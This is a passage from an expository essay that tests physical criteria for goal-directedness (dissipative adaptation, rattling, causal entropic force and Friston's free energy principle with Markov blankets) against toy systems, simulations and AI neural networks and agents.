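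Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality about conditions I and II, and *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives it with deterministic laws of motion instead of random ones. So heat limits how easily a process can reverse, but we can learn almost nothing from the bound about how fast a bacterium can grow.

### Which of two outcomes is likelier

Perunov and colleagues ask a question that is closer to adaptation. If a driven system starts in state $i$, what makes it likelier to end up in state $j$ than in state $k$? Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, give the answer in a compact form:

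$$\frac{P(i\to j)}{P(i\to k)}=e^{-(E_j-E_k)/kT}\;\times\;\frac{P^*(j\to i)}{P^*(k\to i)}\;\times\;\frac{\left\langle e^{-W/kT}\right\rangle_{i\to k}}{\left\langle e^{-W/kT}\right\rangle_{i\to j}}$$

Here $W$ is the work the driving force does on the system along a route, the angle brackets denote an average over all routes to an outcome, and the stars mean that the force runs backwards.

The energy factor favours the state with less energy. The return factor compares how easily the system gets back to $i$ from each state, which matters because a low barrier makes a state both easier to reach and easier to leave. The work factor is the new one, and it equals 1 if nothing drives the system. When the outcomes are broad categories, such as "a crystal", another factor accounts for the number of arrangements in each.

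Perunov and colleagues illustrate the work factor with a particle that hops between three states in a row, which have equal energy and equal barriers between them. If the barriers are $10kT$ high and the particle starts in the middle, it is equally likely to hop left or right. A force then makes the left-hand state and the barrier next to it rise and fall together by $5kT$. A particle on the left still always faces a $10kT$ barrier, so returning is no easier or harder than before. For a particle in the middle, the left-hand barrier regularly drops to $5kT$, and at those moments a hop to the left is 148 times as likely as a hop to the right and releases $5kT$ of heat. Over a whole cycle, hops to the left are about 27 times as frequent, so in this example the particle does drift in the direction that releases more heat.

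### Why more heat is not enough

Suppose that two outcomes are equal in the energy and return factors. The routes to $j$ always absorb $5kT$ of work. The routes to $k$ absorb nothing half the time and $20kT$ the other half, for an average of $10kT$. The average of $e^{-W/kT}$ is then 0.0067 for $j$ and 0.5 for $k$, so $j$ is 74 times as likely, even though its routes absorb half as much energy on average. To a first approximation,

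$$-\ln\left\langle e^{-W/kT}\right\rangle\approx\frac{\text{mean of }W}{kT}-\frac{\text{variance of }W}{2(kT)^2}$$

Absorbing energy makes an outcome more likely only if the absorption is reliable. Perunov and colleagues show that for routes that begin and end in the same state, the contributions of the average heat and of its fluctuations cancel exactly. A driven system can therefore keep heating its surroundings with no net change in its own state.

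The factors are also not independent. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, passes on an anonymous referee's point that the theory favours paths that absorb work over their own reversals, but not necessarily over completely different paths from the same start. Suppose that $j$ and $k$ have the same energy and that the system has a 10% chance of reaching each. The route to $j$ absorbs $10kT$ and the route to $k$ absorbs nothing. The work factor favours $j$ by 22,000 to 1. But the route to $j$ is also 22,000 times harder to reverse, so the return factor favours $k$ by the same amount, and the two outcomes remain equally likely.

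So we need the return probabilities as well as the heat to predict the outcome. Perunov and colleagues concede that anyone who knew all of these probabilities might as well simulate the whole system. They therefore compare only outcomes that are equally easy to return from, and argue that a large system has so many such outcomes that the likely ones will tend to be those the system reached while absorbing energy reliably. This is plausible for typical systems, but we still need evidence from specific cases.

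### Seeking energy and avoiding it

In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England tested the idea by simulating mixtures of 25 chemicals that reacted in randomly chosen ways. The environment could drive some of the reactions, but it drove them strongly only when the chemicals were present in rare combinations. The mixtures settled into finely tuned combinations more often than chance would explain, some with unusually strong driving and others with unusually weak driving.

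Other results also differ on whether driven matter becomes better at absorbing energy. Perunov and colleagues cite an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light into structures that resonated at the frequency of that light, which helps them absorb it. Marsh describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbing work led to lasting changes, but the resulting structures were worse at absorbing work than earlier ones.

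Even simple systems can show either kind of adaptation. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (Werlang, Matos and colleagues, 2022) reports both in theoretical models with only three energy levels. In one model, light lifts the system from its lowest level to a high one, from which it can fall either to the lowest level or to a middle level that the light doesn't affect. Nearly every copy of the system ends up in the middle level, and absorption drops almost to zero. With a different arrangement of levels, the system keeps absorbing light indefinitely. Werlang and colleagues write that the first system behaves as if it were purposefully avoiding energy and the second as if it were purposefully trying to consume it.

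If such a simple system counts as goal-directed, the criterion excludes very little. It also predicts little, because a system may adapt to its energy source by absorbing either more energy or less, and we have to study its structure to find out which.

### Beads that move toward their energy source

The most lifelike example comes from *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, in which De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019) placed aluminium beads in shallow oil and applied a high voltage. The beads joined into branching trees that carried charge to ground and swayed back and forth. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* describes a system of this kind as "foraging" and moving toward the energy source that sustains it, and calls it a missing link between non-living structures and organisms. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* adds that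 such trees need the voltage both to form and to survive small disturbances.

A mathematical model of the electrical forces reproduces the swaying, and the account of foraging attributes the tree's motion to the current and to convection in the oil. This doesn't rule out a goal, since a bacterium's swimming also has a physical explanation. But moving toward something is weak evidence of having it as a goal, since iron filings also move toward a magnet. A better test would be to put a barrier between a tree and its energy source and see whether the tree goes around it, as Romeo would to reach Juliet.

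Unlike the filings, the tree depends on what it moves toward. Some philosophers make this kind of dependence central to their account of purpose. But it is a fact about what keeps the tree in existence, and we can't learn it from the amount of heat alone.

### From dissipation to rattling

England's group later turned from studying how much energy a system absorbs to studying how erratically that energy makes it move. Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues call this "rattling", and in 2021 they tested the idea with small robots. Each robot had two flapping arms and could not travel by itself. The researchers put three of them inside a ring, where they moved by pushing against one another. The group fell into a few repeating "dances" when the arms all flapped in the same regular pattern, but this order faded when the researchers made the flapping more random.

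For a configuration $x$ of the group, the proposed rule is

$$p(x)\propto e^{-\gamma R(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the proportion of time that the system spends near $x$, $R(x)$ is the rattling there, and $\gamma$ is a constant of order 1. If the system can move in only one dimension, $R$ is the logarithm of the spread in its velocity. With $\gamma=1$, a configuration in which the velocity varies a tenth as much is ten times as likely. Sand on a vibrating metal plate shows why. The grains bounce away from the parts that shake and collect along the lines that stay still, because a grain that lands there is slow to leave.

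This improves on looking for high dissipation. The dancing robots keep absorbing energy as their arms flap, but the energy goes into regular motion that preserves the dance. The rule can also be tested, because researchers can measure the rattling in each configuration and check how long the system stays there. It assumes the system is complicated enough to treat its motion as largely random, which would not be true of a pendulum.

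Low rattling has the same problem as persistence as a criterion for goals, since sand on a plate meets it. The dances also depend on the flapping pattern, which the researchers chose. They could get a different dance by programming a different pattern, but the new target would come from them, not from anything the group of robots was trying to achieve.

### What absorbed power misses

Physicists say driven matter has "learned" a pattern if the pattern leaves a lasting change in how the matter responds. The standard example is a spin glass, a material made of many tiny magnets with random couplings between them. If an experimenter keeps switching between a few magnetic fields, the magnets absorb a lot of energy at first, then gradually settle into a configuration that the fields disturb less, and absorption falls. Absorption jumps when an unfamiliar field is applied, and jumps again, but by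 less, when the old fields return.

Zhong, Gold and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning outperforms thermodynamics*, asked how much of this learning can be detected from the absorbed power. They simulated a glass of 256 magnets and generated five random fields. They grouped these into five sets of four, each leaving out a different field, and ran 1,000 trials with each set. In every trial they picked a field at random from the set, applied it for 100 seconds, and repeated this 300 times.

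They then trained a neural network to compress each configuration of the magnets into a few numbers, without telling it which sequence had produced the configuration. They could identify the correct sequence from those numbers in almost every held-out trial, but from the absorbed power they were right only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the neural network could use all 256 magnets, while power is a single number. But power in this system does depend on what the matter has learned, and Zhong and colleagues still found that it carried very little information about which pattern that was. Almost all of the information was in the arrangement of the magnets. This is a reason to examine a trained network's weights and behaviour before its power consumption if we want to know what it has learned.

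### A force toward open futures

Also in 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system toward states from which it has many possible futures. The force is $F=T_c\nabla S_c$, where $S_c$ measures the variety of paths the system could take over a set period and $T_c$ sets the strength of the push. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box. It also swung a pole hinged to a moving cart upright and kept it balanced. These movements look purposeful, but Wissner-Gross and Freer postulated the force and did not derive it from known physics. An ordinary entropic force, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band, comes from the current random motion of molecules. No known interaction pushes a particle according to the variety of its future paths, and the simulation had to calculate those paths before it could apply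 the force. An engineer could build a robot that makes the same calculation and moves toward states with many possible futures, but its program would explain that behaviour without a new force.

### Heat from AI chips

The chips that run a neural network are driven systems in England's sense, since they absorb electrical work and turn nearly all of it into heat. If we tell the grid agent to go to the top-right square instead of the top-left, the chips still carry out the same multiplications in the same order and give off almost the same heat.

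The heat is only almost the same because a chip uses energy whenever a transistor switches, so its power draw depends slightly on the data. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have used precise power measurements to recover secret keys from chips. Someone might learn about a model's prompt in a similar way. But the heat would be a clue to the computation, as the sound of typing can be a clue to what a letter says, and a researcher who has the prompt doesn't need that clue.

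The relation for comparing outcomes doesn't help either, because its terms differ so much in size. Suppose the chips give off one joule of heat, about $2.4\times10^{20}\,kT$ at room temperature, while the agent chooses a move. If the agent is nine times as likely to go left as right, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.2. A 1% difference in heat between the two moves would be $2.4\times10^{18}\,kT$, and the return probabilities would have to cancel nearly all of it to leave 2.2. No one could measure the heat or the return probabilities precisely enough to recover the agent's preference.

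A more promising link between heat and behaviour comes from work on prediction. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, uses an inequality that Susanne Still and colleagues published in 2012:

$$I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}}\le\frac{W_{\text{diss}}}{kT}$$

$I_{\text{mem}}$ is the information a system holds about the present state of its environment, $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the information it holds about the next state, and $W_{\text{diss}}$ is the work it wastes. If a system stores 10 units of information about its environment and only 7 help predict the next state, it must waste at least $3kT$ of work. A very efficient system therefore can't store much information that doesn't help it predict.

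Ueltzhöffer asks what distinguishes living things from flames and stars, which also dissipate energy and can last a long time. He answers that some structures live on small energy differences that others leave behind. These structures can barely collect enough energy to maintain themselves, so they have to be efficient, and efficiency pushes them toward prediction. He presents this as an argument and proposes simulations to test it.

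AI chips are under no such pressure. A chip that draws 700 watts gives off about $1.7\times10^{23}\,kT$ of heat every second. The weights of a model with 20 billion 16-bit weights can store at most about $2.2\times10^{11}$ nats of information. The inequality would therefore allow the chip to hold hundreds of billions of times more useless information than the weights could store. Language models predict text well because engineers trained them to, and the chips would use a similar amount of power if the predictions were bad.

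### One-way behaviour in a running agent

We could apply the mathematics to the agent's behaviour rather than to its chips. For an agent that moves between states, the logarithm of $P(a\to b)/P(b\to a)$ plays the same role as $Q/kT$, although no heat has to be released. Researchers can estimate this logarithm from samples of the agent's output, as Song and colleagues did when they tested for detailed balance.

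In the steady state, a system with detailed balance has no dissipation in this abstract sense. In the three-state system whose loop is twice as likely in one direction as in the other, each trip round the loop in the favoured direction contributes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The night watchman who always walks his round in the same direction would score much higher, as would a faulty program that endlessly repeats the same three steps. The measure shows how strongly a system's behaviour runs one way, so both score high even though only the watchman has a purpose.

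### Training as a driven system

Training is a better match for England's picture. The training examples act as the driving force, changing the weights until the network responds to them differently. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning Parametric Probabilistic Models* extends the comparison by arguing that if information is physical, learning must be too. That is true of any computer that trains a network. But the paper also describes learning as moving a model toward a desirable target, and engineers choose that target.

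The equations about heat don't automatically apply to training. They require every step to have a possible reverse, with a probability that the heat determines. A training step has a size and direction that depend on the loss, and there may be no training example that would undo it. Applying the equations to training therefore requires defining "heat" for weights and showing that the same relation holds. The chips' electricity use can't be the definition, because the same training steps would use a different amount on other chips.

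Low rattling is easier to apply because it concerns only how the weights move. Suppose training could end at either of two settings of a weight, with equal loss. At the first setting, the slope of the loss is zero for every example, while at the second it is 3 for half the examples and $-3$ for the other half. The average slope is zero at both, so gradient descent on all the examples at once would stay at either. But engineers usually train on a few examples at a time. With one example per step and a step size of 0.1, the weight stays still at the first setting and jumps by 0.3 at the second. After enough jumps it may leave the second setting altogether, so we should expect to find it at the first more often.

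This might help explain why a network ends up with one goal when another would have earned the same reward. The coin agent's reward, for example, favoured neither heading for the coin nor heading right. If the updates from different levels agreed more closely for a network that headed right, low rattling would predict that training usually produces such a network. Researchers could test this by preparing networks that follow each policy and measuring how much the updates vary from level to level. They would then train many new networks from different starting weights, move the coin, and count how many networks follow each policy.

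## The free energy principle: persistence described as inference

England asked how a driven system came to have its form. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that some systems last. According to his free energy principle, we can describe anything that persists behind a boundary as if its inside were working out what is happening outside and acting to keep its surroundings as it expects them. If Friston is right, physics lets us attribute something like beliefs and goals to every lasting system, whatever its history and however much heat it gives off.

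### From noise to inference

The argument begins with the same dynamics as a grain in water, a drift $f(x)$ plus noise. Friston assumes that the system reaches a steady state, in which each state $x$ has a fixed probability $p(x)$. The quantity $\Im(x)=-\ln p(x)$ is the state's *surprisal*, which is high for rare states. In the simplest case, the drift then has two parts:

$$f(x)=-\Gamma\,\nabla\Im(x)+Q\,\nabla\Im(x)$$

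$\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise, and $Q$ is a matrix that changes sign when we swap its rows and columns. The part with $\Gamma$ carries the system toward likelier states, which offsets the spreading that the noise causes. The part with $Q$ moves it among equally likely states, like the night watchman walking his loop. All of this holds for the glass bead in its underwater hollow as well as for a cell.

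Friston then sorts the variables into four groups. Internal and external states have no direct effect on each other. They interact through sensory states, which internal states don't influence, and active states, which external states don't influence. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacterium, where the surface is the sensory states and the protein filaments underneath are the active states.

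The sensory and active states together are supposed to form a Markov blanket. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term for a set of variables that makes two other sets statistically independent once we know its values. The genes of a child's parents, for example, form a blanket between the child's genes and the grandparents'. Anyone who knows the parents' genes exactly will learn nothing more about the child's by testing the grandparents. If $\mu$ stands for the internal states, $\eta$ for the external states and $b$ for the blanket, the condition is

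$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

Now suppose we have a guess about the outside, in the form of a probability $q(\eta)$ for each external state. The variational free energy is

$$F=-\ln p(b)+D\left[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the probabilities that the blanket state implies. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never lower than the surprisal of the blanket state. $F$ can be lowered either by improving the guess, which resembles perception, or by bringing about a more likely blanket state, which resembles action. Despite its name, $F$ differs from the free energy of thermodynamics.

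Each blanket state has a typical internal state and a range of likely external states. In the last step, Friston pairs the two and treats the internal state as a code for a guess about the external states. He argues that internal states on average drift toward lower $F$, so that a persisting thing "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference".

Goals enter the theory in the same way. Friston and colleagues refer to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density", which are the states the system usually occupies. But these can be very different from the states it is trying to bring about, as when a commuter spends most mornings in a traffic jam.

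### Three beads on springs

Even a system as simple as three beads in a row in thick fluid fits the description. Springs connect neighbouring beads to each other and the end beads to the walls on either side. The left bead represents the outside, the middle bead the surface and the right bead the inside. Molecular jostling moves them from their resting places by distances $y$, $s$ and $x$ respectively. The middle bead serves as both the sensory and the active states.

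In suitable units, the energy in the springs is

$$E=\tfrac12\left[y^2+(s-y)^2+(x-s)^2+x^2\right]$$

and the steady-state probability is proportional to $e^{-E}$. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in three variables. If we multiply out the brackets, we can write the coefficients as a precision matrix, with rows and columns in the order outside, surface, inside:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

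In a Gaussian, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent once we know all the others. The corner entries are zero, so the surface bead is a Markov blanket between the outside and the inside.

Suppose we see the surface bead at $s$. One spring pulls the outside bead toward the wall and an equally stiff one pulls it toward the surface bead, so its average position is $s/2$. The same is true of the inside bead. If the surface bead is at 2, we should expect the other two to be near 1. We can therefore use the inside bead's position to estimate the outside bead's.

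To complete the story, let the guess $q$ be a bell curve centred on $x$, with variance $\tfrac12$, which is the true variance of the outside bead when $s$ is known. The free energy works out as

$$F=\frac{s^2}{2}+\left(x-\frac s2\right)^2+\text{constant}$$

The slope of $F$ with respect to $x$ is $2x-s$. The springs pull the inside bead with a force of $s-2x$, which is the negative of that slope, so apart from the jostling the bead moves exactly downhill on $F$. The bead fits the description, although nobody would say that it believes anything or acts on its surroundings to get what it wants.

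The example is also symmetrical. The outside bead "infers" the inside bead's position just as well, so the statistics don't determine which end is the agent. The inside bead is also a fairly poor source of information about the outside bead. Its position accounts for one ninth of the variance in the outside bead's position, while the surface bead's accounts for one third. Once the surface bead's position is known, the inside bead's position adds no information about the outside bead.

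### When a boundary is not a blanket

Two things can have no direct influence on each other and still lack the statistical independence that would make whatever lies between them a blanket. The independence can also hold without that pattern of influences. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) showed both points, the first of which contradicts an assumption in Friston's 2013 paper.

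Two stones lying apart in the shade show why. The air warms and cools them, but they have almost no effect on the air or on each other. Suppose the air is at 15 degrees and one stone is warmer than we would expect at that temperature. The air was probably warmer an hour ago, so the other stone is probably warm too. The stones' temperatures are therefore not independent given the present air temperature, because both still depend partly on how warm the air was earlier.

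In symbols, let $s$ be the air temperature, and $y$ and $x$ the temperatures of the stones, all measured from their averages:

$$\dot s=-s+\text{noise},\qquad \dot y=s-y+\text{noise},\qquad \dot x=s-x+\text{noise}$$

If the three noises are independent and equally strong, the stones' temperatures still have a correlation of 0.2 after we fix the temperature of the air. This didn't happen with the beads, because springs pull equally in both directions.

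Friston and colleagues accepted the point and replied that the principle applies only to systems that have both the pattern of influences and the independence, which early papers had not made explicit. The correction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from everything with a boundary to a class of systems, and someone then has to establish how large that class is.

Biehl and colleagues also disputed the claim that a system with a Markov blanket has internal states that encode beliefs about the outside. In the 2013 version, the internal state alone determines the guess about the outside. They constructed systems with a blanket for which no suitable guess exists, and others for which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the true probabilities. Friston and colleagues replied that this gap is the difference between exact and approximate inference, but an approximation with no limit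 on its error is hard to distinguish from a wrong answer.

Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by replacing the actual internal state with the most likely internal state given the blanket state. Biehl and colleagues agree that their proofs don't cover this proposal, but they point out that the blanket alone determines the most likely internal state. In the bead example it is $s/2$, which we could calculate even if the inside bead were removed. It is therefore unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside.

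### How many systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tried to find out how large the class is. They chose the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. For one variable of each kind and noise of strength 1, the entry in the precision matrix that has to be zero is approximately

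$$H_{\eta\mu}\approx-\tfrac14\left(c_{\eta s}c_{\mu s}+c_{\eta a}c_{\mu a}\right)$$

Here $c_{\eta s}$ is how strongly the sensory state influences the external state, and the other terms are defined the same way. The expression is large when part of the blanket influences both sides, as the air influences both stones.

It is zero for a one-way loop in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside drives action, and action changes the outside. So a weakly coupled loop of this kind has a blanket, at least to this approximation. But the derivation of the principle also requires that the circulating part of the drift, $Q$, not link the inside and its actions to the outside and the senses. One-way influences create such links. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing these links requires the influences between groups to be equal in both directions, as they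 are with springs. Living things rarely interact with their surroundings in this way. For example, sunlight turns a plant's leaves without the leaves affecting the sun.

In reply, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact conditions under which the absence of direct influences produces a blanket when the steady state is Gaussian. They argue that whether systems satisfying these conditions are rare depends on which systems we expect to encounter. If each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most entries in the matrices are zero, and the terms that prevent a blanket vanish with high probability. The two stones would still be a counterexample, but most pairs of variables inside and outside a large body do not influence each other directly. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic systems satisfy the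 conditions.

Even where a blanket exists, Aguilera and colleagues doubt that the principle tells us much about what a system will do. They object that some papers on the principle had treated the movement of the most likely position as the same thing as the average drift. In the bead example, the two differ. When the surface bead is at $s$, the most likely position of the outside bead is $s/2$, so it changes whenever the surface bead moves. The outside bead's drift at position $y$ is $s-2y$. With the surface bead fixed at $s$, the average of $y$ is $s/2$, so the average drift is always zero, and a bead that followed it would never move.

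Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, two defenders of the principle, replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022) that the criticism is mathematically correct but does not undermine the principle. They blamed the confusion on an unfortunate choice of notation in a 2020 paper and said that the principle concerns only the average drift. Aguilera and colleagues had anticipated this answer, comparing it to saying that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which tells us very little about what any one organism will do next. They also described a two-variable system that spirals in toward a resting point even though its average drift, for a fixed value of one variable, points away from that point.

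If the mathematics describes an average over many possible histories, a researcher who wants to predict what one system will do after a disturbance still has to study that system's actual dynamics.

### Whose blanket is it?

Even if all the mathematics were correct, there would still be a dispute about what a Markov blanket is. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. As Seth, Korbak and Tschantz explain in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a "Pearl blanket" is a statistical tool that helps a modeller decide which variables to study, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, or a good approximation to one, like the edge of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about real boundaries from a blanket found in a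 model.

Vicente Raja and colleagues call a similar move the "Markov blanket trick". A modeller can redescribe almost any dynamics as inference by imposing a blanket after the fact, so the theory is very hard to refute. They also deny that every interesting system has a blanket, and candle flames are often cited as a difficult case.

Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, answers the denial with a mathematical result. As the number of variables in a system grows, the probability of finding a blanket approaches one, if we accept "soft" blankets that leak a little. But this makes the charge of a trick more serious, because if essentially every large system has a blanket, having one can't distinguish systems with goals from systems without them.

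Three years later, Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, put less weight on steady states, where they say blankets rarely occur. They use blankets of *paths*, meaning whole histories. If we know the full temperature record of the air, learning one stone's temperature doesn't help us predict the other's, so the record is a blanket even though the air's current temperature is not. Path blankets follow directly from the pattern of influences. They are also extremely common. Beck and Ramstead concede that "every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket".

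#### The Watt governor

The standard test case for this kind of description is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outward and partly close the throttle, and when it slows down, they drop and let in more steam.

We can easily describe the governor in Friston's vocabulary. The engine's speed is the external state, the spindle's speed is the sensory state, the angle of the arms is the internal state and the throttle is the active state. The angle "encodes a belief" about the engine's speed. If the governor "expects" 60 turns a minute, the squared difference between the actual speed and 60 serves as the part of the free energy that action can change, and moving the throttle reduces it. The resulting equations describe ordinary negative feedback, and learning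 them doesn't help an engineer regulate the engine better.

Seth and colleagues respond by distinguishing *being* a model from *having* one. The governor is a model of the engine because an outside observer can match the angle of its arms to the engine's speed, but it doesn't use a model to work anything out. A brain that predicts what it is about to sense, and corrects its predictions when they fail, is a better candidate for having one. Seth and colleagues think the distinction is a matter of degree, and that we are justified in saying a system has a model when that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't involve the blanket, and it is much closer to Dung's requirement that attributing a goal should be useful.

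#### Flames and moving boundaries

Other critics think the principle excludes systems it should cover. Organisms constantly replace their matter, so the molecules in a cell's membrane today may be outside it next month. If a blanket must always consist of the same variables, animals and flames have one only briefly. Beck and Ramstead list the philosopher Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) among the works arguing that blankets don't suit systems that exchange material with their surroundings.

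Beck and Ramstead reply by allowing the blanket to move. For a flame burning along a fuse, they place it at the point between the burnt and unburnt parts. This answers the objection about changing material, but the flame now qualifies along with the animal, and we have no more reason to attribute a goal to a flame than to the marble.

#### A modelling method

Many defenders no longer treat the principle as a discovery about which things have minds or purposes. Ramstead agrees with Raja and colleagues that it is at its core a modelling method. He and Sakthivadivel write that the principle "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients", or about whether we can merely describe them as doing so.

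This position is clear and is enough for a useful method, but it means that the principle doesn't distinguish a system that draws inferences from one that only appears to. Someone who wants to know whether an AI agent has goals needs that distinction. We can give a free-energy description of the agent just as we can give a least-action description, so we need some other reason to take the terms "belief" and "goal" in it literally.

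### Finding blankets automatically

If blankets are everywhere, a modeller needs a way to choose among them. Beck and Ramstead propose Occam's razor. Their algorithm searches for the division into object, boundary and environment that gives the simplest account of how the whole system moves.

The algorithm receives a recording of many small elements, such as the positions of particles, and labels each element at each moment as part of the object, the boundary or the environment. It summarises each of these three parts with a few hidden variables, and the object's variables can't directly affect the environment's. An element's label can change over time, but it can't change from object to environment without first becoming boundary. The researchers ran the fitting procedure at least ten times on each example and kept the result with the best combined score for accuracy and simplicity.

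They tried the new algorithm on four simulations. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, an older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, and balls briefly became boundary when they collided. Sometimes it instead labelled the stationary balls as the boundary and the balls swinging on either side as the object and the environment.

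For the burning fuse, the best solution made the burning zone the object, with a boundary in front and behind. The object's hidden variable tracked how much heat the flame released. The flame's position showed up mainly in the environment's variable, which fits poorly with the idea that the inside encodes what is outside. Some other runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but those solutions scored lower.

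The third simulation was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point traces two loops chaotically. The algorithm labelled the point "object" while it was on one loop and "environment" while it was on the other. In the last simulation, a soup of particles formed a cell-like cluster, and the algorithm distinguished a disordered early stage from two forms of the membrane and two forms of the nucleus.

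These results are interesting for anyone who wants a computer to divide a complicated recording into parts. Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they make sense to a human observer, and they warn that this version of the algorithm is unreliable for prediction. They don't claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. The algorithm finds objects, including balls, flames and one loop of a mathematical curve, but it has no step that tests whether an object pursues anything. Beck and Ramstead also acknowledge that choosing the blanket requires a principle from outside the logic of the free energy principle.

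### Chemical spots that divide

In October 2026, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) reported a more direct test, using a simulated chemical mixture that behaves a little like a colony of cells. One chemical is food for the other, which uses it to make more of itself and also decays. With the right settings, the second chemical gathers into round spots that grow, compete for food, divide and die. These spots are good candidates for having blankets because they interact only through local reactions and diffusion, and Friston has claimed that short-range interactions generally produce blankets.

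Pearson simulated the mixture on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points and collected 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long run. For each spot, the inside was the average concentration of the second chemical in its core, and the outside was the average in a ring just beyond its edge. The main candidate for the blanket was the flow of the two chemicals across the edge. If it is a blanket, then among spots with the same flow, knowing the inside should not help predict the outside.

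Pearson measured the dependence between inside and outside in nats, a unit of information, with zero meaning that the two are independent. The dependence was 0.075 nats without taking the boundary into account, and it rose to 0.130 with the flow held fixed. Holding the concentrations at the edge fixed instead gave 0.061, which is about a fifth lower than 0.075 but still far from zero.

The rise occurs because chemicals flow from high to low concentration, so the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If two water tanks are joined by a pipe and we know how fast water is moving through it, we know roughly how much higher one tank's level is than the other's, and can work out one level by measuring the other. Fixing the flow therefore makes the inside and outside statistically related, even if they were unrelated before. A critic could fairly object that this makes flow a poor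 choice of blanket. Pearson still kept it as the main candidate, because searching for whichever variable gave the best result would have been the trick that Raja and colleagues complained about.

Pearson then tried a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding mixture. He measured how much the inside still depended on the region beyond the band, and did the same for discs of the same size placed where there was no spot. Values at or just below zero are noise in the estimate.

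| Dependence in nats | No band, just the flow | Band of 8 grid points | Band of 16 | Band of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A spot has a radius of about 21 grid points, so a band roughly as thick as the spot's radius works as a blanket. But the empty discs used as a control have blankets too, and thinner ones. This shows that a blanket can exist without marking out the thing that grows and reproduces. The spots differ from their surroundings in how far the dependence extends, which reflects diffusion around a spot.

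Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. A much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, rose and fell in nearly the same way (correlation 0.93). The chemical equations contain no step in which a spot estimates anything, so a free energy that changes in this lifelike way is not evidence of inference.

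The study is limited to one chemical model with one group of settings. It compares averages over regions at a single instant, whereas a path blanket would use the whole history of the boundary. The simulated chemistry is also deterministic, while Friston's argument assumes noise. Pearson therefore claims only that none of the thin boundaries he tested is a blanket, not that the spots have none.

### Blankets inside a neural network

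Finding blankets in a neural network is much easier. A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Let $h_k$ be the complete set of numbers in layer $k$. The network computes layer $k+1$ from $h_k$ and nothing else, so once we know $h_k$, the earlier layers tell us nothing more about the later ones:

$$p(\text{earlier},\text{later}\mid h_k)=p(\text{earlier}\mid h_k)\,p(\text{later}\mid h_k)$$

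A network with 60 layers therefore has a blanket at each of the 58 layers between the first and the last. Each blanket must include every unit in its layer, since information could get past it through any unit we left out. Language models also have connections that skip over layers, so their blankets must include the values those connections carry at every position in the text.

We can list these blankets from the network's design without running it. They exist before training, when the weights are random and the output is meaningless, and they are the same in a network that labels photographs as in one that controls an agent. The criterion is therefore very easy to measure here, but it doesn't exclude any network.

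Defenders would probably object that these are the wrong kind of blanket. Friston and colleagues note that the present state of many systems separates the past from the future, but that this doesn't make the present state a blanket of the steady state. A layer resembles such a present state, because the network computes it once and then computes the next layer. A single pass through the network has no steady state, so the principle in its usual form doesn't apply to it.

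The agent that uses the network is a better candidate, because it has something like senses and actions. It receives text from a code editor or a website and sends text back. If the model's weights are fixed, its internal numbers and the files on the server affect each other only through that exchange, so the full log of the exchange is a path blanket. But a payroll program also has a path blanket, which is the record of the hours staff enter and the payslips it produces. We could also draw a blanket around the agent and its editor together, a whole team of agents, or the first 30 layers of the model. We can't tell from the log which of these, if any, has a goal.

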